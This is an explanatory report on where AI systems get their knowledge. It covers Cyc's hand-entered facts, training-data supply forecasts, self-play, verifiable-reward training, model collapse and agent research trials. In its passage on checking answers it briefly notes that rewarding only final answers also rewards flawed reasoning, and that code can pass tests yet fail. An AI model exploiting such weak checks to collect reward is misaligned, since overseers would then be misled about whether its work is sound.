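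In 1991, Lenat expected reading to overtake hand entry in 1994 or 1995, when Cyc had about 10 million facts. By 1995 he had changed the target, and described the first million assertions as a critical mass that would let Cyc start to learn from text in the mid-1990s. He thought the project was approaching that point and had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he hoped that volunteers on the internet would help Cyc reach 100 million facts by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows.

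None of this happened. Cycorp did build programs that extracted some facts from text, but people remained essential. In 2016 Lenat said Cyc was more or less done and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a new company, Lucid, that was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that Cyc's knowledge was still often not broad or deep enough, and that its grasp of English was much weaker than ChatGPT's.

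### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content

In 2008, when Cyc was 24 years old and language models were still a minor research topic, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether Cyc had been worth building. Hanson was the economist who had questioned Moravec's evidence. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, expected that an AI system would some day improve itself very rapidly. He admired Eurisko but thought Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of their predictions, quotes both at length.

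Hanson found Lenat's diagnosis plausible. If AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little, people should write down knowledge until a system could ask questions and read for itself. Nobody else had a knowledge base of comparable size and scope. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge base and translate it into their own formats. He also thought AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc's statements were much tidier.

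Yudkowsky thought a system's ability to generate knowledge mattered more than how much it had stored. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Addition*, he had imagined engineers who didn't understand arithmetic and tried to build a calculator by entering sums one by one. Covering all pairs of numbers up to 1,000 would take a million entries, or a person-century of work at Cyc's early rate. The procedure for adding fits on a page and works for any pair of numbers.

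He also proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and check simple axioms for consistency, but it would have no knowledge of the real world, because words such as "horse" in its entries had meaning only for the people reading them.

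Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, as no leading AI system was built on its knowledge base. Hanson had the order backwards, since GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could write fluent English before it could write Cyc's language. Lenat and Marcus report that when someone asked it to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the object. GPT-3's training data presumably contained vast amounts of English and very little of Cyc's language, and for this kind of learner, the number of examples mattered more than their tidiness.

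Yudkowsky's test doesn't fully support his conclusion, though. A language model receives each token as a number, and it would learn just as well if all the numbers in its training text were consistently swapped for others. The symbols start out meaningless to the model, but it can learn how "horse" is related to "head" and "barn" from how people use the words. So a system can get a good deal of knowledge from relations between symbols, provided it has enough relations and a way to learn from them. Cyc had fewer relations and no such way to learn.

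Hanson was also right that content matters a great deal. Language models got their common sense from text people had written, not from a general procedure for generating knowledge. One commenter on the review would have given Hanson this point because the most useful AI systems relied so heavily on imitating people. Another objected that Hanson had expected progress to come from hand-coding many separate skills and facts, which is hardly how language models came about. Both points are fair. Lenat's premise that AI needed a huge amount of knowledge held up better than his method of supplying it.

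Hardware also mattered more than Yudkowsky thought. In 2008 he guessed that, with the right software, a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson much closer to right, since neural networks improved mainly when developers trained larger ones on more computers. Faster hardware did eventually help with the problem Cyc was meant to solve, but only after researchers stopped entering the knowledge by hand.

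### Too slow, or the wrong form

Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format. If entry was too slow, Cyc is a clear case of knowledge collection holding AI back. But if logic was the wrong format, Cyc would have failed however many people entered knowledge, and its rate of five entries an hour is weak evidence of how much knowledge people needed to collect.

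The first explanation has some merit. Cyc reached only about 30 million of the 100 million assertions that Lenat later set as a target, so a defender can say that nobody has tried the experiment properly. But at the later rate, the other 70 million would have taken about 4,700 person-years, which would have cost less than half a billion dollars at $100,000 per person-year. That was a lot for Cycorp but very little compared with what AI companies now spend. If the first 30 million had brought Cyc visibly closer to reading text on its own, somebody would probably have paid for the rest.

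At 30 bits each, Cyc's 30 million assertions contain about 900 million bits, close to Landauer's estimate for an adult's memory. The match is partly a coincidence, because the assertions overlap and include specialised business knowledge that most adults lack. Still, it's hard to explain the gap between Cyc and an ordinary adult by the quantity of knowledge alone.

The second explanation fits more of the evidence. Cyc's language was too expressive for fast general reasoning, so its staff had to write many special programs. Yet the language still couldn't express everything people know. Lenat and Marcus admit that even English may be unable to convey what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and logic is no better at it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) argued that logic was too narrow a foundation. His own system, Wolfram|Alpha,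 has a formula for the motion of Mars, whereas a system like Cyc might state that Mars is a planet in the Solar System. Wolfram was describing a rival to his own product, but he also suspected that language models, which work nothing like Wolfram|Alpha, could now generate many of the statements in Cyc.

Lenat had a good argument that programs shouldn't be able to learn common sense by reading, since it is exactly what people leave out of their writing. As late as 2023, ChatGPT got some common-sense questions wrong, such as whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. But people still write as if the facts they leave out were true. For example, they mention the roofs of barns without stating that barns have roofs. Cyc's staff had found their entries by looking for what a writer took for granted, and training a language model to predict the next word does something similar automatically.

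Language models had far more material than Cyc and stored it differently, so their success doesn't prove that hand-written logic could never have worked. Cyc's secrecy makes the case harder to judge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc may have had little influence on AI research because it was a closed system. Wolfram asked for access for years and never got it. He wanted to see whether Cyc could help with questions like how many marbles Mary has left if three of her seven fall down a drain.

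Lenat and Marcus proposed that Cyc could use its rules to generate millions or billions of ordinary statements, and developers could train a language model on them. This would help to separate the two explanations. If the model's common sense improved, Lenat's staff would have collected valuable knowledge but stored it in the wrong form. If it didn't, the model had probably already learned the same things from text that people wrote for other reasons.

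## Language models and the supply of human writing

Cyc's staff wrote each entry specifically for Cyc. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes, such as selling a car, settling an argument or explaining a disease, so nobody has to decide which facts to enter or how to phrase them.

### How predicting words picks up knowledge

To predict "melted" in the sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, and it melted," a language model receives everything up to and including "it" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The error is about 6.9 if the model gave "melted" a probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 0.7 if it gave 1 in 2. Training then adjusts the model's numbers to make "melted" slightly more likely after similar text. The text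 already contains the correct next token, so people don't have to label it.

Grammar narrows the next word down to a verb. To predict the word more accurately, the model has to learn something about ice cream and sunshine, and it learns this the same way it learns grammar.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) followed this process in a small open model, Pythia-160M. The model's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a random choice among 63,000 tokens at the start of training, and among 50 after training on about 300 billion tokens. Its score on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones rose from 48%, no better than guessing, to 74%.

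### How much text and how little code

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), 60% of its training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web and 3% came from Wikipedia. Training went through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times.

Later models used far more. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the data and code behind its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 9 trillion. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reused this mix, breaks it down as 76% web pages, 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code, with most of the rest mathematics. Wikipedia, the closest thing in the mix to a deliberate collection of facts, makes up 0.04%. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens.

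The last column of the table shows how long one person would take to type that much text, working 2,000 hours a year at 40 words a minute.

| Model | Training tokens | Approximate words | Person-years of typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 225 billion | 47,000 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 5.9 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 920,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 25 trillion | 5.2 million |

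Cyc took about 2,000 person-years. Comparing this with the time needed to type a language model's training set is imprecise, because typing time leaves out deciding what to write, which usually takes longer, but includes repeated passages and machine-written text.

These are also only the models whose makers have published the size of their training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation for 41 open-model releases. They found that 37 met their standard for stating how much training data was used, but only three met the standard for stating which subjects it covered. The makers of some of the largest closed models, such as GPT-4, have not published even the amount of data.

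The program that trains a language model can be very short. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a program of about 8,000 lines, written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that trains a small chatbot from scratch and lets people talk to it through a web page. At the 2.6 lines an hour that QSM recorded for business software in the 2010s, writing it would take one person about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half. Renting the computers to train a model that can just about hold a conversation costs around $100.

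Nanochat relies on free libraries that took other people much longer to write, and a laboratory that trains on thousands of chips needs much more code to keep them working together. But Lanier's complaint about brittleness matters less for language models, because they can gain skills from more training text without more code.

Faster hardware also helps in a way it never did with Cyc. Olmo 3's main training run processed 5.5 trillion tokens in about 44 days on up to 1,024 processors, or roughly 1.4 million tokens a second. More or faster processors would have shortened the run.

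### Using up a stock

Training language models on human writing did not make people write faster. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the compute that developers use for pre-training grows fourfold each year. At 3% a year, the amount of text doubles every 23 years.

Training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024, doubling every nine or ten months. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) give this figure in *Will we run out of data?*, a forecast from the research institute Epoch AI that they thoroughly revised in 2024. From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4, growth was slightly slower, at a factor of about 2.2 a year. Training sets could grow this quickly only because GPT-3 had used so little of what people had already written.

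Villalobos and colleagues are less sure how fast the web is growing and allow anything from 0% to 10% a year. Google's index appears to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages vanish as new ones appear. In a second estimate, they assume that each internet user writes a constant amount, as Twitter users roughly did, so the total grows only as more people come online, regardless of how fast computers get.

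### How Epoch AI estimated the stock

The main estimate starts with Google's index of the web, which held about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These central figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues get 510 trillion because they combine the full uncertainty in each input, and the uncertainty about the number of pages is lopsided. The true figure could be from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

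Epoch AI then adjusts its estimate of 510 trillion tokens of web text in two ways. Much of the web is junk or repetition, and filtering experiments suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can also keep learning from the same text over several readings, although each one teaches it less, so Epoch AI multiplies what remains by between three and five. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, read four times, is equivalent to about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's own summary, *Will we run out of data?*, gives a central figure of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

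The other half of the forecast is how much text developers will want. One projection simply continues the historical trend. The other works from compute. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (adjustable number) and each token, and the best results for a given amount of compute come from using about 20 tokens per parameter. With compute *C*, the number of tokens is therefore

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}.$$

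A training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues average the two projections and estimate that the largest training sets will match the stock of human writing in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

The date comes sooner if developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the formula gives. They often do, because a smaller model costs less to run for customers. Epoch AI calculates that overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025.

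### The forecast so far

The original 2022 forecast was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that half of a good training set had to come from books, papers and similar sources, which limited the supply to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models could be trained on the same text more than once without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. The estimate grew because researchers learned to make better use of existing text, although people had written little new text in the meantime, and more discoveries of that kind would move the date again.

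By 2026, the published training sets were still well short of the limit of 300 trillion tokens. The largest known sets in 2024 typically had about 10 trillion tokens. At the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, they would have reached 58 trillion by 2026, but DeepSeek-V4's had 33 trillion, about a ninth of the limit. If training sets now grew at that rate from DeepSeek-V4's size, they would reach the limit around the end of 2028. The forecast has therefore held up reasonably well, though the leading American laboratories may be using much more text than DeepSeek without saying so.

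Others think the shortage has already arrived. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) suggests that available text will cover only about 10% of what the next generation of models could use, since 100 times as much compute calls for ten times as much text. This assumes that current models have already used nearly all the available text, which Epoch AI's figures don't support. Elon Musk has said that AI had exhausted all human data, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both statements, pointing out that almost all of these models learned from the public web.

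A lot of writing is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all this text would seriously violate people's privacy, and it would delay the shortage by only a year and a half because demand grows so fast.

A shortage would slow progress gradually. In the usual formula for how a language model's error depends on the number of tokens *D*, when model size is not the limit,

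$$L = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

*E* is the part of the text that nothing could predict, and *B* and β are constants that researchers measure. With *D* fixed, a bigger model can approach this error but not go below it. Epoch AI estimates that enlarging models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens would bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before those gains ran out.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of good web text slowed AI down in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it. The article doesn't measure either effect, so its explanation of why the overall pace held steady is an informed opinion.

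### Words a child hears

People learn to talk from so little language that a shortage of text would not affect them. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 was trained on over 2,000 times as many, Olmo 3 on about 44,000 times as many, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 250,000 times as many. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) estimates that a person hearing 30,000 words a day would need about 821,000 years to hear the 9 trillion tokens used to train one small Llama model.

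These ratios exaggerate the gap in efficiency, because the models learned far more than a 13-year-old knows. DeepSeek's model can write working code and answer graduate-level science questions. A fairer test is to train a model on the same amount of language as a child receives and compare what each learns.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, did this with vocabulary. The data on children came from parents, who had repeatedly ticked off the words that their children could say. There were 1,841 children, aged between 8 and 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Frank fitted a formula in which the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

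$$t^{\kappa},$$

where *t* is the child's age. If κ is 1, each hour of listening counts as much as any other. If κ is higher, later hours count for more.

The children's κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, the odds of saying a word rise 2.7-fold between 20 and 22 months. If κ were 1, they would rise 10%. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Their equivalent of κ stayed close to 1, meaning that more data helped them at a steady rate but did not make them better at learning from further data.

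The experiment shows a real difference but doesn't identify its cause. Children's brains mature over those years, and the parents' lists measure both how many words children know and how well they can speak. Frank's models did rule out one easy explanation, that children do better because adults speak to them in simple sentences.

The standard objection is that children don't learn from words alone. *Reading Without a Reader* treats its comparison as only illustrative, because children also see and touch things and get answers from the people they talk to. Counting what children see narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Epoch AI assumes that a second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text. At that rate, a child who is awake for 14 hours a day takes in the equivalent of about 7 billion tokens by sight by age 13, and Olmo 3's training text is still about 800 times larger. But the 30-token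 figure reflects how coarsely AI systems handle video, and a child's eyes may supply much more.

Children also start with a brain that evolution shaped. The genome, which Kurzweil puts at 23 million bytes, is too small to hold anything close to a training set, but it could give children a much better way of learning. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) puts an upper limit of 10^45 operations on the evolutionary search that produced this way of learning, compared with perhaps 10^30 at most for everything AI developers had run by early 2025.

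If that is where most of the gap comes from, the supply of writing limits only learners as inefficient as today's models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that a combination of better training methods reached the same error with about a fifth of the text. Its experiments started from 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. A fivefold saving would offset a little less than two years of growth in training sets, and it is far smaller than the gap between models and children.

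### Paying people to supply knowledge again

Some knowledge is rare in public writing, however much of it developers collect. People publish finished work and seldom record how they did it. A company might post a spreadsheet that forecasts its profits, but not a record of how an analyst chose the assumptions and fixed mistakes. Developers have therefore gone back to hiring people to write down what they know, as Lenat did.

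One way AI companies collect human knowledge is to pay experts for demonstrations, which are worked examples that a model learns to imitate. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models step by step. It also says that Scale AI, a company that sells training data, has moved from crowds of casual workers to people qualified in the subject.

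The second way is to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Mechanize, a start-up, makes difficult ones from real software. A builder might hide the code of an existing program and ask the model to write one that behaves the same way. The builder can check the model's work by running both programs on the same inputs, without having to write out the right answers. Those come from the original program, which programmers wrote years ago for their own reasons, much as people wrote the web.

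Neither method could produce as much text as the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Experts cost more. At the $150 an hour that METR paid the programmers in its first trial, a million hours would cost $150 million. If the experts typed 40 words a minute throughout, they would produce 2.4 billion words, about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Paying them makes sense only if a model learns far more from a page of their work than from a page of ordinary web text.

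Training on demonstrations depends more on people's working speed than training on practice tasks does. An expert needs an hour to produce an hour of demonstration, however fast the computers are. A practice task also takes a person time to build, but a model can then attempt it thousands of times, so more compute gets more training out of each task. Later models can reuse the task until it becomes too easy.

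Hiring more people also works better than it did for Cyc or OS/360, because one banker's spreadsheet doesn't have to be consistent with another's. A laboratory can get ten times as many demonstrations by hiring ten times as many experts, until it runs out of people with the skill. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories have spent far less on data than on compute, so they can probably afford to spend more on data. It expects data spending to overtake compute spending if data becomes the bottleneck.

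The range of skills to cover may be the harder limit. Forethought thinks that models still apply what they learn from practice tasks poorly to different work. If that continues, automating AI research could mean building tasks for most parts of a researcher's job, or recording researchers' screens as they work. Somebody would have to notice each missing skill and design a task for it, which could be as slow as finding entries for Cyc. Language models can already help write such tasks, so people would mainly have to cover the skills that no program can score.

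## Training data that AI systems make for themselves

Somebody has to spend time building each practice task, even if a model can then attempt it thousands of times. Some AI systems avoid most of that work by producing their own training data. The clearest early example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by imitating moves from human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and saw no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

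1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it spends about 0.4 seconds looking ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations.
2. The program stores every position, together with how often the search tried each move and who eventually won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess at a move comes closer to the search's choice, and its estimate of who is winning comes closer to the result.
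4. The new network plays 400 games against the old one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and plays the next batch.

For each position, the third step reduces the quantity

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

leaving aside a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. Here *z* is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's prediction of it, π_a is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and p_a is the probability the network gave that move at first sight. Nobody has to supply *z* or π_a, because the game produces one and the search produces the other.

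The program can learn from its own moves because searching ahead finds better moves than guessing. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it always played its first guess, and 5,185 when it searched ahead. Each round of training teaches the network to guess moves it previously needed a search to find, and better guesses make the next search stronger.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about 19 a second. Two people playing full-time, at two hours a game, would need 4,900 years to play as many. The program then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

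That score overstates what self-play contributed, because DeepMind had also improved the network's design in two ways, each of which added about 600 rating points. For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same new design on human games. This network was better at predicting strong human players' moves, but the self-taught network could beat it after less than a day of training. A larger version of the self-taught network played 29 million games against itself in 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm and network design, but it had started from human games and also used features that programmers had designed by hand. The result shows that AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games, but it doesn't prove that they did any harm, because the two programs may not have trained for equally long.

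The method needed exact rules and a definite way to decide who had won. The scoring rules that people use for Go don't give a definite result if a game stops before the players have settled the borders between their territories, so DeepMind trained the program with a different rule that a computer could apply to any final position. Chess and the Japanese game shogi also have exact rules, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a more general version of the method that learned all three games.

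Faster hardware helps self-play directly, since every game is pure calculation. People write the rules once, and after that the amount of data depends only on how many games the machines can play.

### From games to code and mathematics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies this idea outside games. Suppose a model attempts a mathematical problem 16 times and an automatic check accepts four of the answers. Each success scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average score is 0.25. In one common method, training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely, weighting each attempt by its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. The four accepted solutions are new training data that no person wrote.

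*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from DeepSeek, reports that training a model on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, without worked solutions from people, raised its score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

The checks on this data vary in strictness. Checking only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. A program can pass its tests and still fail on inputs the tests left out. The strictest check for mathematics is Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer verifies every step. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem as written in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

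If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Useful problems are therefore ones the model solves only some of the time. Self-play provides the right difficulty automatically, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. In mathematics and programming, people usually have to find the problems, and a model that improves quickly soon finds them too easy to learn from.

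*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one model both sets and solves problems about short programs. One example is a program that doubles a number and adds three. In a deduction task, the model is given the program and the input 5 and has to work out the output, 13. In an abduction task, it is given the program and the output 13 and has to find an input that produces it. In an induction task, it is told that 1 gives 5, 2 gives 7 and 5 gives 13, and has to write the program. Before accepting a problem, the system runs the code to check that it works, does nothing dangerous and gives the same output every time.

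The model also gets a reward for setting good problems. If it solves a problem in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − *s*, or zero if every attempt fails. For example, the reward is 0.75 for a problem it solves a quarter of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards setting problems that it can solve, but only occasionally.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. The second gain is more surprising because the model had practised only on programs. The "zero" in the title means only that people supplied no problems. The model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, so it was much further from a fresh start than AlphaGo Zero was.

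A common objection is that such training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yang Yue and colleagues made this case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when each had hundreds. This suggests that training had concentrated on a few successful approaches and dropped others. The finding applies to the models and training runs of that time, most of which were small by current standards. It is harder to apply to the models that proved long-standing conjectures in 2026, because nobody had previously solved those problems in any number of attempts.

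### Proofs that were not in the human record

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on about one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

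Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so its focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at its peak. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI had a proof for every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The main new idea was an additional equation that the model constructed. The result also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension.

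In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that ran many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day the system had a complete proof, which the proof checker Lean accepted. The system later improved the result twice.

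PSI's proof uses ideas from several earlier mathematicians, so it extends the human record. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, thinks humans would very likely have proved it given some more years. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) believes the proof because Lean has certified it and human experts have gone through it and understood it.

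Some of OpenAI's results contradict what most experts believed, which makes them stronger evidence that its system can go beyond human writing. In October the system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted assumption about how long it takes to find values that make a logical formula true. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis, so a model that only predicted what researchers would write would have kept assuming it. OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2.

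It is unknown how much of this ability came from self-made training data. OpenAI and PSI both describe the models as unreleased, and neither account covers the training. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks probably played a large part, since it has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. But the models had also learned from published mathematics, and making many attempts at each problem may have helped them a lot. In PSI's case, Aaronson doesn't know how much the surrounding research system contributed compared with the model. Whichever mattered most, a reliable check let the developers pick correct proofs from many attempts, and those proofs can now serve as training data for the next model.

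Lean checks whether a proof is correct but not whether people can follow it. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, complained that OpenAI's paper was impossible to read without help from AI and that its citations were often irrelevant (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). One would expect these faults if training had rewarded correctness much more than clear writing, though the paper alone can't show that it did.

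### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this effect "model collapse" and demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

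When each model learns from text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text, and each model writes 1,000 words for the next to learn from. Even if the first model learns the word's frequency exactly, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear in the text it writes, in which case no later model will see it.

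| Generation | Rare words left, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

By then the 16 surviving rare words are about six times as common as they were, so the text contains roughly the same number of rare words in total but much less variety. Real models also make mistakes, which the next model learns as if they were facts.

The later models in this experiment trained without the original text, which developers have no reason to throw away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models trained on language, images and molecules collapsed when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to that data.

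They also proved this for a simple case, fitting a line or its equivalent in more dimensions to noisy data. If new data replaces the old, each generation adds the same amount of squared error, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times what it was after the first. If the data accumulates, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the pool. Its random errors move the fit only a tenth as far and add only a hundredth as much squared error. The total is then at most

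$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}$$

times the error of the first generation. After ten generations that is 1.55 times, compared with ten times if the data is replaced, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Training on a pool that keeps growing takes more and more compute, so Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), let the pool grow but trained each model on a fixed-size sample. The models got worse gradually instead of collapsing. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers mean different things by collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error stays limited, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it may stop falling, which is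 still a problem for a developer who wants better models.

This isn't strong evidence against training on self-play or verified proofs, where the system doesn't learn from its output indiscriminately. AlphaGo Zero learned from moves improved by search and from game results decided by the rules. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues experimented with numerical problems and news summaries and found that selecting synthetic data with a verifier could prevent collapse, even if the verifier sometimes made mistakes.

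But a check for correctness doesn't preserve variety. If a model solves a problem by one method nine times out of ten and by another the tenth time, a checker accepts both, but the rarer method can still disappear, as a rare word can. This would fit Yue and colleagues' finding that trained models lost some of the approaches their starting models had used. Developers can counter this loss by keeping old data and rewarding unusual solutions, but they have to do so deliberately.

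### Work that no program can score

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. A program can't reliably decide whether a research question is worth asking or whether an explanation helps the reader. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

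Their main evidence comes from a study that all three of them co-wrote. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

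The agents did all the engineering without help and suggested directions close to the ones the human researchers had taken. They then tested their ideas on small, artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. An AI reviewer did not accept any of their drafts in dozens of rounds. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A fairly good check was not enough in this case because the agents couldn't use its criticism to improve the research.

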